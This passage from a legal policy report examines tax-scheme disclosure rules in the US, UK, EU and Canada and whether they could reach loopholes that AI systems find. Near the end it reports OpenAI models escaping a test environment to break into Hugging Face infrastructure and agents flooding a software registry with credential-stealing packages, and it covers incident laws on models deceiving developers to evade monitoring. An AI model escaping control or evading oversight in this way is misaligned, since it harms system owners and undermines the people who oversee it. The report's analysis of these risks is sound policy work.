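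### Three proposed remedies

Blank rejects the simplest solution, abolishing the penalties for not reporting, because cautious taxpayers would then report very little and aggressive ones nothing. Blank instead proposes that whenever the IRS names a new scheme, it also publish an "angel list" of harmless deals that nobody needs to report. By 2009 the IRS had listed 34 schemes, and none of the original announcements included an angel list.

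David Schizer, a law school dean, objected to earlier angel lists, which exempted certain deals from reporting, because taxpayers argued that their own questionable deals resembled the exempt ones. Blank would therefore exempt only deals that match the list exactly, and anyone who wrongly relied on it would face the highest penalties for failing to report.

An angel list also tells aggressive taxpayers which harmless deals they could report to waste officials' time. Blank proposes fining anyone who reports a deal on the list, unless the IRS has given permission in a private ruling. The proposal is modeled on a California law that fines people up to $250 for repeatedly calling the emergency number without an emergency. Blank suggests no amount for tax reports, but at $5,000 each, the 99 decoys in the example above would cost the company $495,000.

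Because the list must be narrow, a company could avoid the fine by reporting harmless deals that differ slightly from those on it. Blank acknowledges that the fine would not cover every kind of over-reporting.

The last remedy would change what companies send the IRS. The agency's form had seven lines for describing a deal, but taxpayers often wrote "see attached pages" and added a long account written for the IRS. Blank would make companies attach what they had already told their chief executive, directors or shareholders about the deal. A board paper that mentioned only the tax saving would suggest that the deal had no other purpose. Blank would exempt individuals because they seldom write such papers. A company that expected to hand over its papers could learn to write them more carefully.

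### Silence and redesign in Britain

One way for British promoters to avoid reporting a scheme is to pay a lawyer for an opinion that it meets no hallmark. HMRC does not accept such an opinion on its own as an excuse. The *Finance Act 2026* (2026) also puts pressure on lawyers who help promoters by removing restrictions on naming those lawyers publicly. A lawyer who took no part in promoting a scheme, but cannot show this without revealing a client's confidential information, can sign a declaration instead. A false declaration can lead to a penalty and publication.

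Promoters can also change the scheme. The National Audit Office found in 2012 that many newly disclosed schemes were earlier ones that promoters had adapted after the law changed. To escape the reporting duty as well, a promoter has to remove the features that trigger a hallmark. The UK's hypothetical tests make this harder, as Curzon Capital found. American rules cover redesigned schemes through the "substantially similar" test, which also produced the flood of swap reports. Even so, Blank writes that most sophisticated US taxpayers move on from listed schemes to gaps that the IRS has not yet noticed.

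A promoter who does report a scheme can try to profit from it, because customers may mistake the official reference number for approval. The number shows only that HMRC has a record of the scheme. HMRC can counter this by publishing the number with the promoter's name, any court rulings and a warning that users may have to pay the disputed tax upfront, according to HMRC's guidance. HMRC can also number schemes that promoters haven't reported, but those decisions can fail in court. Property 118 Ltd won an appeal against such numbers in 2026, Tax Journal reported.

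### Offshore promoters and disposable companies

Most of the remaining UK promoters have at least some presence abroad, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body (Tax Adviser, *Finance Bill 2025-26*, 2026). A foreign company can ignore a British fine if it has no UK assets for HMRC to seize.

The government targets the British businesses that foreign promoters need. Since 2022, HMRC has been able to impose extra penalties on UK firms that help promote schemes that have a foreign promoter. The 2026 Act adds promoter action notices, which order a business to stop supplying goods or services that a promoter uses to sell avoidance schemes. HMRC expects to send them mainly to banks, insurers and social media companies. A business that disobeys faces a penalty of £1,000 a day, according to Hansard's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2026), the official record of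 a parliamentary debate.

HMRC can issue these notices only after it certifies that the promoter has broken the new ban on promotion or an earlier order to stop selling a scheme. Before that, it can send the supplier a preliminary notice on suspicion. An opposition MP warned that a bank might close an innocent customer's account as soon as it received a preliminary notice. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, expected the plan to place a significant extra burden on financial firms even after the government scaled it back.

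Promoters can also abandon a company when HMRC acts against it. Professional Passport, a trade website for the contractor industry, reports that many promoters ran almost identical schemes through separate companies. An order against one company did not bind the next. Penalties may go unpaid when a company is in liquidation. In 2024, TaxWatch found no sign that any promoter of avoidance schemes had been prosecuted in the previous five years.

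HMRC can make some of the people behind these companies personally liable for the companies' tax and penalties. It can also ask a court to freeze assets or close a company, and promoters can be banned from serving as directors.

### The UK's countermeasures

HMRC's powers against promoters have grown since 2014, when it gained the power to demand disputed tax from users upfront and a separate regime for high-risk promoters began. HMRC's *Promoters of tax avoidance schemes* explains that a promoter who meets certain conditions can receive a conduct notice, which sets rules for its behaviour. If the promoter breaks those rules, HMRC can ask a tribunal to approve a monitoring notice, which brings closer supervision. Parliament later added stop notices, which order a promoter to stop selling a particular scheme, and breaching one is now a crime.

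HMRC's September 2026 guidance, *Anti‑avoidance information notices*, lists most of the other powers now available. The table shows the main ones, all in force, by the year of the law that introduced them.

| Year | Power | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Upfront payment notices | Users |
| 2014 | Conduct and monitoring notices, later also stop notices | High-risk promoters |
| 2017 | Penalties for enabling a scheme that fails | Designers, sellers and other helpers |
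| 2020 | Personal liability for a company's tax and penalties | People behind promoter companies |
| 2022 | Court orders to close companies or freeze assets | Promoter companies |
| 2022 | Public naming on suspicion of avoidance | Promoters and their suppliers |
| 2026 | Ban on promoting certain schemes | All promoters |
| 2026 | Promoter action notices | Banks, insurers, social media companies |
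| 2026 | Anti-avoidance information notices | People connected with promotion, and others who hold information about them |

In July 2025, the government also planned to make it a crime for a promoter not to report a scheme, and HMRC (2025) included the offence in its draft measures. Critics objected to strict liability, which would mean that prosecutors did not have to prove intent or dishonesty. The Chartered Institute of Taxation argued in Tax Adviser's *Draft Finance Bill 2025-26* that the law should punish people for creating abusive schemes, not for failing to report them.

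By November, the government had dropped the offence. Under the Act, which became law in March 2026, failing to report a scheme still leads only to civil penalties.

The Finance Act 2026 bans promoting schemes with "no realistic prospect of success". HMRC can also make regulations banning particular schemes that are unlikely to work and likely to harm the people who buy them. Parliament must approve these regulations. By June 2026, the UK Parliament's list *Finance Act 2026 Work packageable things* showed none, but the general ban applies without them.

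The bill set a penalty of up to £1 million for breaking the ban, plus £5,000 for each person who took part in the scheme. For the firm with 200 clients in the earlier example, the maximum would be £2 million, equal to all its fees. Breaking the ban is also a crime. The Chartered Institute of Taxation feared that this strict-liability offence could apply to ordinary advisers whose advice turned out to be wrong. Ministers replied that they did not intend to target honest mistakes.

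The ban does little about new loopholes, because a promoter who finds a real gap in the law can argue that the scheme has a realistic prospect of success. The new information notices are better suited to investigating such schemes. HMRC must first suspect that a scheme exists, but it does not have to show that the scheme fails before asking for documents such as marketing material, step-by-step plans and fee agreements. Ignoring most of these notices is a crime that can lead to two years in prison, whereas a promoter who fails to disclose a scheme before HMRC asks about it risks a fine.

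HMRC expected the measures in the 2026 Act to have a negligible effect on tax revenue in every year up to 2030–31. It said it was targeting the small number of promoters who remain.

### Who stayed in the market

HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* describes how the selling of these schemes shifted from leading accountancy firms and banks to small specialist promoters who operate online. Earlier schemes offered high earners investments in Hollywood films or gold bullion. By 2018–19, according to Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise*, promoters were selling disguised-pay schemes mainly to middle-income contractors and agency workers.

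Some of these promoters approached health workers who returned to the National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic. Others went back to people whose loan schemes had failed and offered them another. Umbrella companies, which employ contractors and handle their pay, often run these schemes. *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary*, published by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, puts the number of umbrella companies involved in 2020–21 at 70 to 80.

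HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* attributes most schemes to a small group of persistent promoters. If the 20 to 30 active promoters had served all 31,000 individual users in 2020–21, they would have averaged between 1,000 and 1,550 customers each. A business of that size needs advertising, payment systems and staff, which gives HMRC many ways to disrupt it.

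Large firms may have left because they had more to lose than companies that exist only to sell one scheme. A bank or an accountancy firm that is publicly named can lose its other clients. HMRC's reports do not show how much of the withdrawal was due to the duty to report.

### Which responses need a sales network

Some of these tactics make sense only for someone who is selling a scheme. A taxpayer who uses an AI system to find a personal loophole has no customers to impress with a reference number, and an individual cannot escape a tax bill by dissolving a company and starting another. The UK's ban on promotion and its notices to banks and social media companies would have little effect on this taxpayer, because nobody is promoting a scheme.

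Taxpayers could still go offshore by using a foreign company's AI service. HMRC might put pressure on the company through British banks if it charged a fee and promoted schemes. But someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home needs no bank or advertising to find a loophole.

Redesigning a plan to avoid the hallmarks needs no sales network, and AI could make it much cheaper. A user could give a system the list of hallmarks and ask for a plan that meets none of them. In the SocioHack experiment, the model often reworded an old trick to fit a new rule, although those rules came from a simulation and did not include reporting hallmarks. AI could also make legal cover cheaper. The language models that accepted many flawed tax plans as "viable" might just as readily produce an argument that a plan need not be reported, though HMRC would have no reason to accept it as an excuse.

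Companies would also continue to over-report. Describing a harmless deal now takes hours, which limits how many decoys a company can file, but a language model could write the descriptions in minutes. A cautious company might use the same model to report every plan that could conceivably count as a loophole.

Not disclosing a plan might become the most effective response. HMRC's other sources, such as rival promoters and customers, may not exist when one taxpayer uses a plan alone. HMRC could still send that taxpayer an upfront payment notice, since these notices go to users, but only after it has found the plan.

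## Legal limits on forced disclosure

A tax authority that cannot find a taxpayer's private plan might instead demand a report from the company whose AI system helped devise it. Courts in Europe and the United States have generally let governments require reports on tax planning, even when the planning is lawful. They have struck down parts of these requirements, mostly because they intruded on a lawyer's work for a client or because officials skipped a required step in making the rule. Lawmakers can correct a skipped step, but an ordinary law cannot override a constitution or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

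### What lawyers may keep secret

Legal professional privilege lets people keep what they discuss with a lawyer secret, even from the state. DAC6 allowed member states to excuse lawyers from reporting when a report would breach privilege. But a lawyer who used this exemption had to tell the other intermediaries in the deal that they had to report it. Belgian lawyers challenged the notification requirement, and the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies and Others* (2022).

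The judges reasoned that the Charter protects the fact that someone has consulted a lawyer as well as the advice itself. A notice to another intermediary reveals the lawyer's name and the lawyer's view that the deal is reportable, and the other intermediary must then pass the name to the tax authority. The judges accepted that fighting aggressive tax planning can justify some intrusion, but they found this one unnecessary. Every other intermediary already has a duty to report, and can avoid it only by proving that someone else has filed the same information. The authority can also question or audit the taxpayer.

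The EU has since changed the provision so that, from 1 January 2026, lawyers who rely on privilege have to notify only their own clients (Vlasceanu, 2024, *Legal Professional Privilege under DAC6 in the Wake of Recent ECJ Judgements*).

A second Belgian case, C-623/22, was about whether tax advisers and other professionals have the same protection. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Combating aggressive tax planning* (2024), only lawyers do, because of their special position in the justice system. An AI company has an even weaker claim than a tax adviser. But national constitutions may protect more people. Six days before that ruling, Poland's Constitutional Court struck down rules that made certified tax advisers disclose privileged information, according to KPMG's *CJEU decision on the validity of DAC6* (2024).

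Lawmakers cannot solve the problem by declaring that tax advice isn't privileged. Luxembourg came close to doing so by requiring lawyers to give the tax authority information about their tax advice unless this would expose the client to prosecution. After a request from Spain, the authority asked a law firm for all its documents on a Spanish client's company purchases, and fined the firm when it refused. In September 2024, the EU Court of Justice found that the rule violated the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights because it removed almost the whole field of tax law from protection.

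In Canada, the dispute is about information that privilege does not cover. When Parliament expanded the tax reporting rules in June 2023, it exempted anything a lawyer reasonably believes to be privileged. But the law firm MLT Aikins notes in *Recent developments underscore importance of solicitor-client relationship in tax planning* that the existence of a transaction generally isn't privileged. The Federation of Law Societies of Canada, which represents the profession's regulators, argues that lawyers also owe their clients confidentiality and loyalty. Its lead lawyer said in Law360 Canada's *Legal regulators challenge new tax law* that the rules put these duties in conflict with a lawyer's personal interest in avoiding a penalty.

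In November 2023, a court in British Columbia suspended mandatory tax disclosure rules for legal professionals. It based the suspension on the harm each side would suffer in the meantime (the "balance of convenience") and left the constitutional question for later (Canadian Bar Association's *Injunctive relief on new tax mandatory disclosure rules* (2023)). Parliament then excluded the disclosure rules from the tax act's general criminal offence, backdating the change to June 2023. The Federation of Law Societies of Canada sees this as an attempt to avoid its argument under section 7 of the Canadian Charter, which protects liberty (*Advocacy on Behalf of Canada's Law Societies*). The Federation amended its petition in April 2025, and the court had not set a date for the main hearing when the Federation last described the case.

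Earlier rulings favour the lawyers. In 2016, Canada's Supreme Court struck down part of the Income Tax Act that denied privilege to lawyers' accounting records (Osler's *Identity of tax clients solicitor-client privileged* (2016)). The court held that collecting tax was important but could not justify the intrusion, according to Lawson Lundell's *Supreme Court safeguards solicitor-client privilege from requests under the Income Tax Act*.

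These cases could affect AI developers when a law firm uses an AI system to advise a client. The developer is not a lawyer, but its report might reveal that the client had consulted the firm, and the EU Charter protects the confidentiality of that consultation. Lawmakers could exempt systems that lawyers use for clients and have the client report instead. But taxpayers would then have a reason to do their AI-assisted planning through a law firm.

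### Privacy and self-incrimination

DAC6 can require a report on an arrangement that is lawful, genuine and not abusive. In C-623/22, the EU court accepted that this interferes with private life, which includes the freedom to organise one's own affairs. The report shows officials the results of a taxpayer's planning, and having to file it may discourage lawful planning. Wahl (2024) explains in *ECJ Ruled on Reporting Obligations for Aggressive Tax Planning* that the court still upheld the duty because the public interest in preventing avoidance outweighed the intrusion. The same reasoning would probably support a duty to report lawful AI-found strategies that show similar warning signs, but a duty to report every conversation about tax would be much harder to defend.

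The challengers also argued that terms such as "arrangement" and "participant" were too vague for a law that carries penalties. The court replied that a law may use general terms if it is clear in the vast majority of cases, and that professionals can be expected to take care in judging their risks. KPMG reports that the court interpreted "participant" to include the taxpayer but generally not an intermediary. A law on AI-found strategies could therefore define loopholes imperfectly, as long as an AI company could apply the definition in ordinary cases.

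Neither EU ruling decided whether taxpayers may refuse to report because prosecutors could use the report against them. In 2022, the court found that the right to a fair trial did not apply to the lawyer's duty to notify, because that duty arises before any legal dispute. In a master's thesis, *The Taxpayer's Dilemma*, Ionescu (2025) argues that DAC6 needs clearer safeguards because some penalties for not reporting may count as criminal under European human rights law.

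In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not punish bookmakers who refused to register and pay a federal tax for fear of incriminating themselves. Almost every state banned bookmaking, so registering came close to a confession. Tax avoidance is different because its users claim to be acting lawfully. US companies also have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a corporate developer could not refuse to report for this reason. Self-incrimination is mainly a problem for individual users whose plan turns out to be evasion, and lawmakers could address it by barring prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it.

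### How US agencies make the rules

American opponents have had more success challenging how the IRS adopted its lists. In 2016, the IRS named certain deals with small "captive" insurers as transactions of interest. A captive insurer belongs to the business it insures or to that business's owners. CIC Services, a firm that advised on such deals, sued before it had broken any rule. The IRS argued that an old law barred lawsuits that would stop the collection of a tax, and that the firm therefore had to disobey the notice, pay the penalty and then sue for a refund.

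In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously let the firm's challenge to an IRS reporting requirement go ahead. The firm objected to the cost of reporting, which it would bear even if it never owed a penalty. Wilfully failing to report could also be a crime, so the IRS's approach would have required the firm to risk prosecution before a court would hear its challenge.

The following year, a federal appeals court set aside an IRS listing in *Mann Construction v. United States*. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule binds anyone. The IRS had skipped these steps when it listed a type of employee benefit trust in 2007, and the court found that Congress had not exempted it from them. Later in 2022, the US Tax Court rejected the IRS notice on conservation easements for the same reason.

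The IRS reissued its rules on conservation easements as a formal regulation in October 2024 and those on captive insurers in January 2025. Each took almost two years from proposal to final version. Reissuing the rules as regulations resolved the objection in *Mann Construction*, but opponents of the captive insurance rules sued again in 2025 over their content.

A two-year process is slow if AI systems can produce new schemes within days. Congress could speed it up by writing hallmarks into law or by expressly allowing the IRS to list schemes without waiting for public comments. The comment requirement comes from an ordinary statute, so Congress can make exceptions.

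### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are most lenient when the government requires only plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial".

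Tax reporting has also survived this kind of challenge. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer refused to name clients on an IRS form for large cash payments. An appeals court rejected the lawyer's free speech objection because the form collected information the government needed and did not make the lawyer spread a political message.

Disclosure duties on technology companies have held up less well in court when they required opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court objected that California was making companies give opinions about potential harm, even though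 the assessments were confidential.

A legislature would therefore face less legal risk if it asked an AI company for a plan's steps, the tax provisions it uses and the expected saving. Asking whether the plan defeats the purpose of the law would be riskier, because the taxpayer and the IRS often disagree about that.

### Conversations with an AI system

A taxpayer who plans with a chatbot may not get the same secrecy as with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, an early US ruling on the question, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read about 31 documents, seized by the FBI, that recorded a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to outline a possible defence after learning of the investigation.

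Rakoff's first reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. The second was that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train Claude on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Third, Rakoff found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff considered this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said that their client had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not told Heppner to do so, so the question was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had directed its use, Claude might have counted as their agent. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. By typing privileged information into Claude, Heppner also gave up the protection that information already had.

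A related US rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not cover Heppner, who had acted without instructions from a lawyer. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which a person without a lawyer had used ChatGPT. The Michigan ruling would rarely help with tax planning, because most people do it before they expect a lawsuit.

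The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the court in *Heppner* left open whether a non-public AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the result. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who needs an AI translator would also lose the privilege.

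*Heppner* concerned documents that agents had already seized under a warrant, and it does not require AI companies to report anything. If a law made companies search every customer's conversations for loopholes, customers could argue that the government was using the companies to search private papers without suspicion, which the Fourth Amendment restricts. US law on child sexual abuse material avoids some of this difficulty because it requires online services to report such material when they learn of it but expressly does not require them to look for it. A similar rule for loopholes would be easier to defend in court, but a company could avoid having to report most loopholes by not looking for them.

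### Trade secrets

AI companies may also object that a report would reveal how their systems work. Under DAC6, the summaries that national authorities share with each other must describe an arrangement in abstract terms, without disclosing commercial, industrial or professional secrets. A report on a strategy found by AI could likewise describe the strategy without revealing the model's design or training.

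In the United States, trade secrets can count as property. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it had promised to protect. The government can still require companies to submit them.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, objecting on trade secret and free speech grounds. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A confidential report to a tax authority would expose less than a public summary, provided officials kept it secret.

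## Whether existing laws already reach AI developers and deployers

A new duty to report AI-found strategies is needed only if existing law doesn't already require their disclosure. Tax disclosure rules might already cover some of them. Several newer laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, and a lawful strategy might conceivably count as one.

### A general-purpose chatbot

Suppose a consultant who has just made a large profit pays $200 a month for a general-purpose chatbot. The consultant asks it how to reduce their tax bill, receives a plan that resembles the Son of BOSS tax shelter, and carries out the plan. In the United States, the chatbot's developer has to report the plan only if the developer is a "material advisor" under federal tax law.

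The developer must first have made or provided a tax statement, a term that the IRS's *§ 301.6111–3* (2022) defines broadly without mentioning software. A court could decide that the developer provides the chatbot's answers to its customers, or that it only supplies a tool, as the maker of a spreadsheet program does. Employers are responsible for their employees' tax statements, but that rule covers people who make statements on someone else's behalf, and a chatbot is not legally a person.

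If a scheme is reportable because of secrecy, a refundable fee or a large loss, an adviser has to disclose it only if they know or reasonably expect that the client must report it. A developer whose staff never read the conversation could usually deny knowing or expecting this. But the regulation sets no such condition for listed transactions, so ignorance would not help a developer whose chatbot reproduced one.

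The fee threshold would exclude the developer in the consultant's case. Even for a listed transaction, an adviser to an individual must earn more than $10,000 from the deal. The consultant would have to subscribe for more than four years to pay that much, and the entire subscription would have to count as a fee for this one plan. With 10,000 such customers, the developer would take in $2 million a month and still not reach the threshold, as long as each customer's deal counts separately. A large company might pay the developer millions, but only fees for a tax strategy, advice or implementation count, so someone would have to work out what share of a general software licence paid for the plan.

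The IRS could change this result without new legislation. The regulation lets it name more classes of people as material advisors, which might include AI companies. When it names a transaction of interest, it can also lower the fee threshold for that transaction. After *Mann Construction*, it would probably have to invite public comments before doing either. Material advisors must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the client went ahead with the transaction. A company whose chatbot has millions of users could have to follow up on many questions that people asked only out of curiosity.

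The UK sets no minimum fee for counting as the promoter of a tax scheme, and after the Smartpay ruling a developer that advertises help with tax might count as one. Its best defence would be that it could not reasonably have known enough to recognise or report the scheme.

That defence may not work under DAC6, which excuses unwitting helpers but not those who design an arrangement or make it available. If a court decided that the developer had designed the consultant's plan, the developer might have to report a conversation that none of its employees had seen. A court might well treat the consultant as the designer instead, and the consultant would then have to report the plan if it was cross-border and met a hallmark.

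### A firm that sells AI tax planning

A firm that uses a language model to produce tax plans for paying clients would probably be a promoter or intermediary in the UK and the EU, for the same reasons as an accountancy firm. If it advertises that its software understands tax, it would struggle to argue that it was unable to recognise a tax scheme.

The plan must still meet a hallmark to be reportable. If the software tailors each plan to one client, the UK hallmark for standard documents may not apply, but the UK's hypothetical tests for secrecy and premium fees apply either way.

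In the United States, the outcome again depends on price. The table uses the example of the Son of BOSS taxpayer who saves $198,000, and assumes the options are on shares because, for individuals, losses on foreign currency deals can be reportable from $50,000 instead of $2 million. It compares two firms that don't require secrecy, one charging 10 percent of the tax saved and the other charging a flat $500 with no refund.

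| Price | Fee | If the IRS has not named the scheme | If the IRS has listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the tax saved | $19,800 | Only the taxpayer reports | Both report |
| Flat fee | $500 | Nobody reports | Only the taxpayer reports |

The taxpayer in the first row must report even an unnamed scheme because the fee depends on the tax result. The flat fee does not trigger this requirement. If competition between AI services lowers prices, fewer plans will be reportable, even though more people will be able to afford them.

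Existing law still applies to human advisers who use AI. An accountant who copies a chatbot's plan into a letter to a client has made a tax statement, just as if the accountant had devised the plan.

### A company whose own agent finds the scheme

An AI agent might find a tax scheme while managing a company's cash or the contracts between its subsidiaries. If nobody outside the company advised it on the scheme, there is no material advisor, and the company has to report the scheme as the taxpayer.

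In the United States, a company must report a tax scheme if the IRS has listed it or if it produces a loss of at least $10 million, among other triggers. Under the regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.6011-4 Requirement of statement disclosing participation in certain transactions by taxpayers*, this duty depends mainly on what appears on the tax return, so a company may have to report a scheme that none of its employees noticed.

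The regulation defines a transaction to include all facts relevant to the expected tax treatment and any series of steps that form part of a plan. The company might object that its agent's trades were unrelated and so not a single transaction, but this objection would be weak if the agent's records showed that it chose the trades for their combined tax effect.

In the UK, a large business could miss the 30-day deadline for disclosing in-house schemes if its AI agent acted in March and staff found out only at the year-end audit. HMRC's allowance for late discovery would presumably apply. The exemption for small companies would presumably also apply, whether an employee or an AI agent devised the scheme.

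Sarah Osmond, who leads HMRC's work on audit and governance for large businesses, told a KPMG webinar on 29 January 2026 that AI use was becoming a focus when HMRC assesses how companies manage tax risk. According to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Use a Focus for Monitoring Tax Governance, HMRC Official Says* (2026), she said a company's AI strategy should cover use by individuals as well as by the whole business. She also suggested policies to deal with gaps in what companies know about their tax teams' use of AI.

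Such questions might lead an inspector to a scheme, and they give companies a reason to track what their agents do. But they are about a company's controls, and Osmond's remarks did not create a duty to describe loopholes an AI system finds.

### Would US law catch the o1-preview plan?

The apparently new tax plan from OpenAI's o1-preview is a good test of the American categories, because the IRS has never listed that exact plan. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) wrote in Tax Notes, in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, that the result fulfilled their 2022 prediction that AI would be able to generate tax strategies from legal texts alone. Anyone who reads about the plan can now try it without paying an adviser.

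Most of the categories would not cover such a taxpayer. The plan is public, so no adviser is imposing secrecy, and there is no fee to refund. The IRS has not named it as a transaction of interest. In the earlier example, the taxpayer's share of the loss was $900,000, below the $2 million threshold for individuals. Because the taxpayer holds 90 percent of the fund, each leg of the straddle would have to move by more than $2.2 million for the loss to reach that threshold. But if the straddle used foreign currency contracts, the $50,000 threshold could apply. The IRS (2004) has also exempted certain losses from the loss category.

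The plan might still be reportable as a listed transaction. The IRS warned taxpayers in *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003) about a scheme that used a common trust fund and offsetting investments to create deductions. This was probably the known strategy on which Blair-Stanek and colleagues based their prompt for o1-preview.

A taxpayer must report anything substantially similar to a listed scheme. Under the regulation, a scheme can be substantially similar even if it involves different entities or relies on different sections of the tax code. The new plan is meant to produce the same kind of result as the old one, a tax loss without a matching economic loss. Both plans use the same kind of fund and depend on other participants who pay little or no tax on the gain.

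The IRS has already extended its listing of this family of schemes well beyond the original version. *Notice 2003-76* (2003) traces how the agency first listed a straddle scheme that used layers of partnerships, then treated a version with a different type of company as substantially similar, and later did the same with the common trust fund version. Covering the o1-preview plan would arguably be a smaller extension than either of these.

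The taxpayer could argue otherwise. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published a legal discussion of how the plan differs substantially from the closest known strategy. In particular, the fund sells both legs in the same tax year, and the other participants put in more money between the sales. The taxpayer might also challenge the 2003 notice itself, as the company in *Mann Construction* did with a later one. But reporting is the safer choice, because "substantially similar" must be read broadly, and a plan that is new to researchers can still be close enough to an old one to fall under the reporting rules.

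It would be much easier to avoid disclosing a plan that resembled no named scheme, especially if the plan did not produce a loss. Ten of the 36 strategies in the Shelter Check dataset only postpone tax. A new plan of that type could delay tax on $50 million of income without reaching the loss threshold, because it might not produce a loss.

### What counts as an AI incident

Three US states have passed laws with nearly identical definitions of a "critical safety incident". The laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU's AI Act has a similar duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

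| Law | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office |

The text of the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers four kinds of incident:

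- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

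A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or what amounts to a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human supervision.

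Suppose agents built on a frontier model used a new loophole for thousands of companies, and the state lost $2 billion in tax. The amount is large enough, and the law counts intangible property. But a state arguably loses no property when it fails to collect tax that nobody legally owed, and thousands of separate tax returns may not be a single incident. The conduct would also have to be of a kind the law lists, such as theft, and lawful tax planning is not theft. The conduct might qualify if the agents had evaded their users' control, but an agent that finds a loophole while doing its job has not done so.

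The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. If an AI agent exploited a gap in securities law and wiped billions off a company's market value, the loss would therefore not count as property damage under the act. According to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, which aligned some key definitions with California's.

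The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four kinds of incident. From 2028, it also requires annual outside audits of the largest developers, but these check whether a developer manages catastrophic risks as the law requires. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027, the same as New York's.

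These state laws put the duty to report on developers, so a tax firm that builds its service on someone else's model has no duty to report. They also leave out models trained with less computing power than the threshold. The model that found loopholes in the SocioHack experiment was presumably far below it.

California's legislators deliberately kept the definition narrow by limiting some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Tax disclosure, by contrast, doesn't depend on harm having occurred, because a report is most useful before a scheme has cost anything.

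The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader in one respect, since a single death is enough. It also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The harm can be indirect. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude lost tax revenue. A lawful tax plan also doesn't breach a rule that protects fundamental rights.

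A loophole in a safety rule could be different. Suppose a haulage company's agent finds a gap in the limits on drivers' working hours and lawfully schedules longer shifts, and an exhausted driver then causes a crash that kills one person. The model's developer might have to report this in the EU, because the model indirectly led to a death. It would not have to in California, because one death is too few to count as a catastrophic risk and nobody lost control of the model. If the same schedule caused no crash, neither law would require a report.

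The EU definition has proved hard to apply even to cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about this, but did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the definition may be at least part of the reason. The European Commission's guidelines already extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Extending it to lawful tax planning would go much further, because tax planning is very different from the risks named in the accompanying code of practice, such as weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

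*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm, so the haulage company's schedule might qualify even without a crash. It is still doubtful that a tax loophole would qualify, because the definition covers harm to individuals, property or the environment.

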